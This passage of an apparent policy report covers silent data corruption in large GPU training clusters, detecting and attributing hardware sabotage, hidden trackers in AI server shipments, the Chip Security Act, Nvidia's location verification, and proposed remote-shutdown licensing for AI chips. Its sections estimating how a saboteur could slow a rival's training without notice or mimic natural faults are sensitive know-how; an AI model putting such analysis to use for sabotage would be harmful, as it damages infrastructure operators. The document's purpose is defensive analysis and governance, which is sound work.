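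A slow machine holds up all the others. According to measurements cited in *MCCL* (2026), slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and those from faulty hardware can last much longer. Engineers can usually find the slow machine because it is the last to join each exchange of data. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a Meta tool that searches for such machines continuously. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang, the tool identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time.

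If a saboteur slowed every machine equally, no single machine would stand out, but the slowdown would have to be small to escape notice. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because GPUs ran slower in the midday heat. A constant slowdown of 2 percent would add only about a day to a 54-day run.

Numbers that are wrong but plausible are the hardest errors to deal with. Unlike an invalid number, which stops the run, they can let training appear to progress without the model getting better. Meta (2025), in a post on AI hardware reliability, warns that the effects can take weeks or months to show.

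### From faulty processors to Llama 3

Engineers at the largest internet companies first ran into silent data corruption in ordinary processors. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), a paper from Google, describes "mercurial" cores, calculating units within a processor that pass the factory's tests but sometimes give wrong answers. According to *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, Google found them after a harmless change to a software library made servers use some rare instructions more heavily. A data-analysis system began to give wrong results, and the same few servers were responsible each time.

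Google found a few processor cores per several thousand machines that silently corrupted data. One made an encryption error that canceled itself out when the same core decrypted the data, but any other machine decrypted it into gibberish.

Meta, then called Facebook, published a similar study the same year. It tested hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months and found hundreds of faulty processors, including one that was making files vanish from a database. According to *Unreliability At Scale*, a single core in that processor calculated 1.1 to the 53rd power as zero instead of 156 (rounded down), so the software treated the files as empty. The same core calculated 1.1 to the 52nd power correctly, and the machine logged no errors. Engineers had to cut 430,000 lines of code down to 60 to isolate the error.

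By 2025 Meta estimated that silent corruption affected about one device in a thousand, a rate it linked to the denser circuits of accelerators. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would contain about 100 devices that sometimes miscalculate.

According to the Llama 3 report, Meta trained its biggest model on up to 16,384 GPUs and recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, and the other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 186 minutes. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, faults in the GPUs' fast memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Meta attributed only six to silent data corruption. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, so engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and the cluster spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

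Those six are only the cases Meta noticed. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that a permanent GPU fault can distort a model's weights without causing any visible anomaly in training, so published counts understate the problem. Google has estimated that it had one silent corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

### Fifteen faulty servers

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines how real hardware faults affect a model. The researchers obtained 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because they miscalculated, paired each with a healthy server, and trained identical models on both. Their software fixed the order of every operation. Any two healthy servers therefore gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

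They first compared the results of individual parts of the model, copying the correct values back to the faulty server each time so that errors could not build up. Three servers made no errors in this test, but on the worst server nearly 3 percent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. The errors came in bursts, and some values were off by a factor of hundreds or more. But when the team compared whole gradients, the errors were small, at most 5.1 percent of the size of the true gradient. In a run that averaged gradients from 1,000 copies of the model, noise of that size from one copy would shrink to about 0.005 percent.

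The team then let the errors accumulate. Each of the 15 faulty servers had nearly the same training loss, a running measure of the model's mistakes, as its healthy partner, but their weights drifted apart. One server showed no difference for 450 steps before its weights began to drift. Most drifted at similar speeds even though some servers made far more errors than others, which suggests that a small error is enough to change the course of training.

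A model whose training takes a different path is not necessarily worse. Ma and colleagues also further trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of test questions. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the one from a healthy server, and their answers differed no more than if the team had shuffled the training data. On one faulty server, however, the loss jumped near the end of a task, and the finished model answered none of the questions correctly, compared with 91 percent for the model from a healthy server.

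Random faults like these would be an unreliable way to sabotage a rival's model, because they would usually do no measurable harm and occasionally do so much that the developer would notice and start again. However, the experiment used one server at a time and fairly short runs, and in some tests comparing results reduced the load on the hardware, which made errors rarer. No loss spikes appeared when the team trained models from scratch, though they do occur in longer training runs.

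The effect of an error also depends on where in the calculation it falls. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) used simulated faults to find the most vulnerable steps and then protected those steps. This kept training close to normal and added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time. They tested the method only on models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

### Hidden defects at ByteDance and Meta

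Reports from 2025 and 2026 show how hard it is to find the cause of a failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts, over three months, 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one. The same symptom often had different causes. In one month of large jobs, hardware or other infrastructure caused 21 of 62 illegal memory accesses, and the engineers' code caused the other 41. ByteDance also stopped jobs 9,582 times in the three months to change code or data. When a fault appears just after such a change, engineers will naturally suspect the change.

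Zheng, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance later studied 23 GPUs with confirmed silent faults (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026). The company caught only a quarter of the faults before deployment. Another 40 percent appeared about a year after deployment. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits. Error counters, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Some of the GPUs failed every time engineers repeated the job that had exposed them, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

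In one case, engineers restarted a run ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of the attempts, at different steps. A software bug would usually have caused a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected hardware. In other cases, they spent days or weeks looking for software bugs that did not exist.

Meta's newer figures come from a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions and class 37 of them (5.5 percent) as silent corruption or other numerical errors. That is a higher share than in the Llama 3 run, but the category is broader. All 37 came from seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. One investigation began when 32 neighboring parameters, out of 2 trillion in the model, jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server had held those parameters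 and found the fault there.

### What extra crashes would cost

Crashing a rival's machines is the crudest way to slow its training. The delay depends on how long the cluster runs between failures on average (M), how long it takes to save a checkpoint (C) and how long a restart takes (R). If operators save a checkpoint at regular intervals of length T, the share of time they lose is roughly:

lost share ≈ C/T + T/(2M) + R/M

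Saving takes up C/T of the time. Each failure also destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half an interval, and then the restart takes R. Operators who save too often waste time on saving, and those who save too rarely lose more work in each crash. The best interval is √(2CM), which gives:

lost share ≈ √(2C/M) + R/M

*GoCkpt* (2025) derives the same result in slightly different notation. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter Chinese model, used this trade-off to choose an interval of 48 minutes. That would be the best choice if, for example, saving took 48 seconds and the cluster failed once a day.

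The Llama 3 run had a mean time between failures (M) of 186 minutes. If saving takes 10 seconds and a restart takes 5 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 8 minutes, and the run loses about 7 percent of its time. Doubling the number of failures cuts M to 93 minutes and raises the loss to about 11 percent. A 54-day run would then take two or three days longer.

Even that would require the saboteur to cause 419 additional crashes. The seven faulty servers at Meta caused about five interruptions each before engineers removed them. If each sabotaged server did the same, doubling the failures would take about 80 of them, or 4 percent of the cluster. The real number would probably be higher, since most crashes are easier to trace than numerical errors. A more cautious saboteur could keep failures within the normal range, as Stuxnet's designers did by disguising their damage as wear,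 but a quarter more crashes would delay the run by less than a day.

Larger clusters are more vulnerable. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to restart, so only 44 percent of its time would go to training. The formula fits poorly here because it assumes that restarts take little time. If a saboteur doubled the failure rate to one every 9 minutes, a cluster that needed 10 minutes to restart would make almost no progress.

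Meta had to solve this problem because of ordinary faults. Its new system divides the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a machine fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80 percent. With a failure every 9 minutes, stalls would take up about a third of the time. That is a serious loss, but a rival with such a system would be hard to stop with crashes alone.

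### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

The quickest check on a suspicious result is to repeat the calculation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) proposes a method that flags suspicious updates and recalculates the latest training step. It worked well against simulated intermittent faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It would not catch a chip that makes the same mistake every time, like the core Google found whose encryption errors canceled out when it decrypted its own output.

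Repeating a calculation also proves little unless healthy hardware gives exactly the same answer twice. GPUs often do not, because they may add numbers in a different order between runs, which changes the rounding. ByteDance therefore fixes the order in all its production training. Zheng and colleagues found that fixing the order changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent.

Next, engineers can run the same work on different machines and compare the results. ByteDance's system splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data, and compares short fingerprints of the numbers they produce. A mismatch points to a group of machines, which operators remove so that training can resume within an hour. If they cannot tell which half is wrong, they run the same work on spare machines to find out.

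If every copy is wrong in the same way, which the Fast16 malware could cause, Zheng and colleagues fall back on machines known to be good and on the manufacturer's tests. To find a flaw in the GPU's design, engineers would have to compare its results with those from a different kind of chip and allow for small differences in rounding.

Engineers can take a suspect GPU out of service and test it. The three standard tests that Zheng and colleagues tried found only between 20 and 37.5 percent of ByteDance's defective GPUs, since many faults appear only with particular operations and particular numbers. Replaying the exact job that went wrong works much better. When the team added code to record intermediate results, two of the GPUs made fewer errors, probably because the extra work changed the timing. A fault that disappears during testing is therefore not a sign of an implant designed to evade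 tests. Engineers can also examine the circuits under a microscope, but this is too slow and destructive for routine use.

Engineers can check whether a GPU is causing the errors by moving it to a healthy server and putting another GPU in its place. If the errors follow the GPU, the fault is in the GPU or its firmware. If the replacement has the same errors, the cause is more likely the original server's board, power supply or cooling. Engineers can also overwrite the firmware with a clean copy and run the job again, but they should save the old version first, because it may be the only evidence of tampering.

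The last step is to look for a pattern across all the failures, which requires operators to know each part's production batch, delivery route and firmware version. Even a strong pattern can have an innocent cause. Salpekar and colleagues traced a rise in storage failures at Meta to a firmware bug that stopped drives from saving new data. Without the maker's explanation, a sudden rise in failures linked to one firmware version could easily have looked like an attack.

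### Forty failures where twenty were expected

Suppose an operator expects 20 GPUs from one production batch to fail over some period, and 40 do. If failures are independent, the chance of 40 or more is about 1 in 19,000. An operator who checked 500 different batches, routes and firmware versions would still have less than a 3 percent chance of finding one such result by luck.

That calculation depends on the expected figure of 20 being right. If the right figure for this batch was 30, the chance of 40 or more failures rises to about 1 in 22. Failure rates change between generations of hardware. *Leto* cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 GPUs had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100. The operator must also count defective GPUs rather than interruptions, since one defective GPU can interrupt training many times.

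Even if the excess is real, a poor production batch explains it as well as sabotage does. The 1 in 19,000 chance was calculated for a normal batch, so it doesn't show why this one is abnormal. If investigators start out believing that a poor batch is 99 times as likely as sabotage, the failure count leaves those odds at 99 to 1, because either cause would double the failures. A finding that is ten times as likely with sabotage as with a poor batch would lower the odds to about 10 to 1, and another independent finding of the same strength would make them roughly even.

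The most useful findings are those that a poor batch and tampering in transit would produce at different rates:

| Evidence | Poor batch | Tampering in transit |
|---|---|---|
| Same batch at other customers | Fails as often | Works normally |
| Maker's production records | May show a problem | Show nothing unusual |
| Same batch, different delivery routes | Similar failure rates | Failures concentrated on one route |
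| Firmware on the failed parts | Matches the maker's copy | May not match |
| After installing clean firmware | Failures continue | Failures stop, if the firmware was the cause |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. A careless freight company can damage a shipment, and a dealer may have installed unofficial firmware to hide that a part is used. Tampering at the factory would look much like a bad batch, because it could affect every customer regardless of delivery route. Investigators would then have to find the physical cause of the failures and ask whether the manufacturing process could have produced it.

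The errors themselves may also help investigators tell sabotage from faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports statistics on the kinds of wrong values that natural defects cause, based on three million hours of simulation on a model of a data center GPU. Investigators could compare suspicious errors with these patterns. Identical errors on many GPUs would suggest a shared cause, such as a design flaw, a software bug or sabotage, since natural defects differ widely from one chip to another. But a skilled saboteur could use the same research to imitate a common fault.

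A wave of failures during a diplomatic crisis is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems. Chips bought together age together, and Google's trouble began with a routine software change. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists hidden defects, aging and aggressive voltage settings among the natural causes of faults that appear only under heavy load. A lab that pushes its machines harder because it fears falling behind may therefore cause a wave of failures itself.

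### Blaming a rival, or missing an attack

A government could mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage by a rival. If about one GPU in a thousand miscalculates, any large cluster will contain defective chips, and a search prompted by a crisis will find them when tensions are already high. An official who hears "1 in 19,000" may take it for the chance that nobody tampered with the hardware. The government could then retaliate against a state that had done nothing. The companies advising it may not be neutral, since a lab that has missed its deadlines or a supplier that has shipped bad parts might prefer to blame a foreign state.

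Mistaking an attack for a fault can do limited harm, because the immediate remedy is the same. Operators remove the machine, go back to a checkpoint from before the errors began, and continue, without needing to know who caused the problem. But the errors will return if the spare parts came through the same compromised dealer or the replacement server runs the same altered firmware. Operators therefore have good reason to trace every serious fault to its source, even when nobody suspects a foreign state.

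Routine practice often makes that impossible. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance prefers to remove a whole group of suspect machines rather than keep thousands of GPUs idle while it looks for the exact cause. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that operators exclude servers because of confirmed failures or poor performance, or as a precaution, so an excluded server is not necessarily defective. The cloud company that lent Ma and colleagues its 15 faulty servers planned to repair them and put them back into service. These practices help keep a cluster running, but they would destroy much of the evidence of an attack. Operators could preserve some of it cheaply by keeping a few failed parts from each delivery untouched, along with their firmware and shipping records.

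A government can wait for that evidence before accusing anyone, since the machines will be running again long before the investigation ends. A circuit or piece of firmware that the maker cannot account for would be much stronger evidence of tampering than any count of failures, but it would not identify who had tampered with the hardware.

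## Location trackers in AI server shipments

An unfamiliar device inside a server may be a law-enforcement tracker rather than a sign of spying or sabotage. US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, Reuters reported in August 2025 in a story reprinted as Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge of the tactic said officials used it only on selected shipments under investigation, which they thought might end up illegally in China.

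Although a tracker does not harm the server, hiding one in a crate can involve the same steps the NSA took with exported routers.

### In the packaging and in the servers

Five other people who worked in the AI server supply chain told Reuters they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. The trackers were usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging and others inside the servers. None of the five knew who had installed the devices or where along the route.

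The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, typically takes part in tracking shipments, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations may too. Agents sometimes need only administrative approval to install a tracker. At other times they get a warrant, which makes the results easier to use in a criminal case. They may tell the company shipping the goods if it is not a suspect, but they do not have to. Dell said it knew of no government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and Super Micro would not discuss the matter. A customer who asks even an honest manufacturer about trackers may therefore learn nothing.

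Export investigators have used location trackers for decades, for example to follow aircraft parts. In 1985 the US Customs Service, with a search warrant, intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it. Fortune (2025) calls the use of trackers in chip shipments relatively new, which makes sense because the United States has restricted exports of AI chips only since 2022.

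Smugglers already knew about the trackers when the story came out. Two China-based resellers of controlled chips said they regularly searched diverted servers for them, and another person had seen videos of resellers removing trackers. An affidavit in a US criminal case that month quotes a message sent to one of the defendants about checking a batch of servers for a tracker: "you must look for it carefully." A tracker can be useful even if smugglers find it, because it may already have led investigators to the warehouse where the smugglers unpacked the servers. Searching also takes time, particularly if smugglers have to open every server.

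### How much hardware gets through

The defendants in that case allegedly shipped chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. Later cases are much larger. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send AI chips worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news report from June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes what is probably the same case, the indictment that month of a Super Micro co-founder for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors. If an accelerator and its share of the server cost $40,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 accelerators, more than three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.

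These are accusations, and nobody has a reliable total. But it has become hard to defend Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covers a later investigation that put the trade in the billions of dollars.

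The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no sign of diversion. Such cases are hard to settle because a tracker could show whether the company's chips had left Southeast Asia, but not whether a Chinese customer was using them over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed that gap separately, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, exporters now need a license to ship advanced accelerators to any data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies barred from buying the chips.

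### How a chip can prove where it is

A hidden tracker follows a crate, whereas location verification works after installation and with the owner's knowledge. In the most widely discussed method, which TechSpot describes, a server at a known place contacts the chip over a secure channel and measures how long the reply takes. To show that the reply came from the right chip, the chip can sign it with a secret key stored in its circuits, as it does for attestation.

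Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, and the measured time covers the journey in both directions, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time / 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because winding cable routes, network equipment and the chip's own processing all add time. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but no signal can travel fast enough to make a distant chip seem close.

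This works well when the permitted location is far from any forbidden one. The Chinese island of Hainan is just under 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply would rule out China. The test would have to be much stricter in Taipei, because the Chinese mainland is only about 180 km away and a reply from there could arrive in 1.8 milliseconds. A chip that really is in Taipei might fail the stricter test if its connection is slow.

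Checking from several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Twenty miles changes the round-trip time by only about a third of a millisecond. The method can therefore show which country a chip is in, and sometimes which city, but not which building.

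The test measures the distance to whatever device signs the reply, so it also depends on how well the chip protects its key. A chip can be moved between checks, and an offline chip cannot reply. But a missed check is weak evidence of smuggling. Suppose that in one month 1 percent of 100,000 tracked GPUs miss a check because of repairs or network trouble, and that smugglers have taken another 200. Only one in six of the 1,200 GPUs that failed to reply would have been smuggled. Investigators would still have to visit the sites or question the owners, but they would have to account for only 1,200 GPUs instead of 100,000.

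Alphabet may already track its in-house AI chips across its data centers to guard against theft, according to two unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, so it does not have to persuade a suspicious customer to accept the tracking.

### The Chip Security Act

In early May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, set out a plan to track AI chips and block unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Ten days later, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would have required chipmakers to include location verification technology in AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill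 to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. Their first attempt failed in the House. Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) lists the bill among the measures missing from the version the House passed that September.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill anyway on 26 March, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0.

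By then its sponsors had loosened the text. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's version with the original. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but quotes the relevant clauses. The deadline for exported chips to have some security mechanism went from 180 days after enactment to one year. The Commerce Department would get two years, instead of one, to assess stronger mechanisms. It would no longer have to require them, and could take up to two more years after the assessment if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, if at all.

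The committee's version also lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, such as electronic location checks or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for the auditors. The most concrete new duty may be to tell the department whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still where it belongs, and whenever there is evidence of tampering.

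Feasibility is still disputed. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate the technology on that scale without deploying it. It says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. A prototype can show that location checks work on a chip, but not how many chips in permitted locations would fail them because of poor networks around the world. A gradual rollout would settle that question, and the bill's long deadlines leave plenty of time for one.

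Foster undercut the association's objection in November 2026, when he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could do what the bill asked, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Even if he is right, the association's objection could still hold for its other members. A company can also believe that tracking is possible without believing that it will stop smuggling.

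The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In June its sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the House defense bill. Under that version, the Commerce Department would first assess possible mechanisms (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The Senate's defense bill would include the act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report on Senator Banks's website. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the final defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That group probably includes the Chip Security Act.

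### Nvidia's rule for foreign cloud companies

On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software relies on data from the servers and on communication delays. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites in person. It gave no start date for the new requirement.

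Fleet Intelligence had been largely voluntary since Nvidia introduced it in 2025. Pressure on the company grew in November 2026, after news reports of a relationship between Huang and an executive whom US officials believe to be a Chinese spy. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the executive's former employer is under US investigation for smuggling GPUs. Nvidia had already begun to tighten its rules. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published by Tom's Hardware in early November, reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

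The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single very large training cluster. The new rule will raise that number, but it applies only to companies that identify themselves as cloud providers. A shell company that resells servers before anyone installs them would never run the software. Nvidia could still catch a provider that bought 10,000 GPUs and could account for only 6,000. That would make it riskier for a real cloud company to secretly resell some of its chips.

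Some sellers see an advantage in the tool. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a US server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were a hurdle for honest customers, but his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approved for GPUs. Supporters of the Chip Security Act similarly argue that the United States could sell more freely to countries such as Malaysia if it knew the chips would stay there.

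### Trust after a tracker comes to light

A buyer who finds a hidden tracker learns that somebody opened the shipment, but not what else they did. A smartphone-sized tracker taped inside a box is easy to recognize and throw away, but a small device inside a server is more worrying because the buyer may not be able to tell whether it reports a location, copies data or interferes with the machine. The message in the criminal case ends with "Who knows what they will do," which expresses the same uncertainty.

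Location trackers give lawful buyers reason to worry too. Agents can install them without telling the manufacturer, and the customer under investigation may turn out to be innocent. Officials have not disclosed how often they use trackers, so foreign customers cannot judge the risk of receiving one, though it is probably small for a well-known company with no links to smuggling. Still, if a hospital or a foreign ministry found an undeclared device in one of its servers, the United States would find it harder to argue that its chips are safe to buy.

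Hidden trackers can also help a saboteur. If buyers expect to find law enforcement devices, they may mistake a more dangerous implant for one. A tracker can reveal which organization ended up with a smuggled server, which is the kind of information the CIA needed for the Farewell operation. So to a buyer, a harmless tracker could be preparation for sabotaging the next shipment. But resellers who search every server for trackers are more likely to find other added hardware, though not altered firmware.

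Disclosed tracking avoids much of this. A customer knows that the software is there, can monitor what it sends and can refuse to buy the hardware. Martin reports that Fleet Intelligence is open source, so outside experts can search the published code for hidden functions. They cannot confirm that the chip's own firmware has none, but that doubt would exist without the tracking software.

Tracking software that runs on every server gives hackers another possible way in, even if it is disclosed. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025 against building kill switches into its chips, saying there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Software that only reports a location is safer than software that also accepts commands. But customers may doubt that the software will continue to only report locations, since Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill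 in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a license to operate.

The Chinese government has also objected to disclosed tracking. It criticized the American proposals and summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors, before Reuters reported on the hidden trackers. China's reaction is weak evidence of how other countries would react, because China has an obvious interest in keeping smuggled chips untraceable. Disclosed tracking probably damages lawful buyers' trust less than hidden tracking does in other countries, and it may make export licenses easier to get.

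That advantage depends partly on whether investigators keep putting undeclared devices inside servers, because such devices give customers less reason to believe that the disclosed software is the only tracking. Investigators could limit the damage by hiding trackers only in the packaging, but they would then lose track of the servers as soon as smugglers repacked them.

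## Remote shutdown of AI chips in a crisis

The operating licenses that Bill Foster plans to propose in 2027 could stop a chip from working. Location checks cannot do this, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out in defending them. Researchers have been designing operating licenses for several years, mainly to make smuggled chips useless and to enforce future treaties. But a government that could withhold licenses could also shut down chips that a rival had bought lawfully.

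### Commands, licenses, linking limits and lost support

The proposals differ in who controls the chip, whether the owner can escape by disconnecting it, and whether the controller can undo the effect.

| Design | Who holds the keys | Does it affect offline chips? | Can the controller undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command | The maker or a government | No | Yes, unless it destroys circuits |
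| License that must be renewed | The maker, a regulator or several governments | Yes, when the license runs out | Yes, by issuing a new license |
| Limit on linked chips | Whoever approves the group of chips | Yes | Only if the limit is adjustable |
| Loss of updates and support | The maker, perhaps on government orders | Yes, but slowly | Yes, by resuming support |

The controller signs a shutdown command with a secret key and sends it over the internet. The chip checks the signature and stops. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) rejects this approach because no signal can reliably reach a chip that its owner has taken offline, shielded and moved to an unknown place. Some shutdowns would also be permanent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which a chip that detects physical tampering blows microscopic internal fuses and never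 works again.

A chip that requires a license stops running unless someone keeps renewing the license. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants every high-performance data center AI chip to contain a security module that can enforce such licenses. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes that the manufacturer or a regulator renew them periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains the parts such a system needs. The license is a signed file that permits a set amount of work. A meter counts the work, for instance in clock cycles, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Each license names one chip and carries a serial number, so the owner cannot copy it to other chips or use it twice. Ansari summarizes a scheme from the research institute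 RAND in which an unlicensed GPU would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance.

Petrie would build thousands of separate locks into each chip. Each lock controls a small but essential function, such as routing data, and repeats the same cycle:

1. The lock generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the license issuer.
2. The issuer signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a license.
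3. The lock checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the function stops.

Ten thousand of these locks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits, then do the same on each additional chip. Ansari suspects that protecting the locks against known attacks would make them larger.

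Licensed chips can stay offline because the owner can carry the random numbers out and the licenses back in on a storage drive. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 locks each, the two sets would total only about 80 gigabytes. But in Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a blackout would stop the chips until new licenses arrived.

A limit on linked chips would leave every chip working but make it hard to combine large numbers of them for training. RAND's version would allow fast connections only within a fixed group, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128. This works because training sends far more data between chips than running a finished model sends to its users. A group that produces 10,000 words a second needs to send out only about 60 kilobytes a second, while a single exchange of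 gradients for a trillion-parameter model involves about two terabytes.

O'Gara and colleagues list two unsolved problems: how to change the limit securely after the chip leaves the factory, and how to replace a broken chip in an approved group. Until someone solves the first, a government could not tighten the limit in a crisis. New training methods may also make the limit less effective. According to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the computers exchanged data only once every 38 minutes.

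A maker can withdraw support without any special circuits in the chip. It stops supplying firmware, spare parts and engineers, and the equipment gradually becomes less reliable and less secure, though an accelerator might still run for years. CNAS's proposed module would make the loss of support much more powerful, because it would also block chips with out-of-date firmware. A maker could then stop one country's chips by denying them a required update.

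### What today's chips can already do

Intel's On Demand program already requires some customers to buy licenses before they can use certain processor functions. CNAS says chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the features that licensing would need. Apple uses them to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that the chips in its data centers haven't been compromised. The H100's counters for operations, data transfers and power use could serve as meters. In November 2023, researchers from the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security showed how an Intel processor's security module could be used to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model, according to a Wired story excerpted by CNAS (2024).

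AI accelerators that stop working without a government's permission are still only a proposal, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), and Nvidia publicly opposes building kill switches into its chips. Existing chip features mostly protect an owner from outsiders, but a license lock would have to resist tampering by the owner, who can take the chip apart.

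CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari cites another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the work began at the end of 2026, remote shutdown would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie's earlier firmware version could be ready much sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips with common security features could support it within a year, but concedes that attackers with expensive equipment might defeat it. Owners of chips already abroad could also refuse the update.

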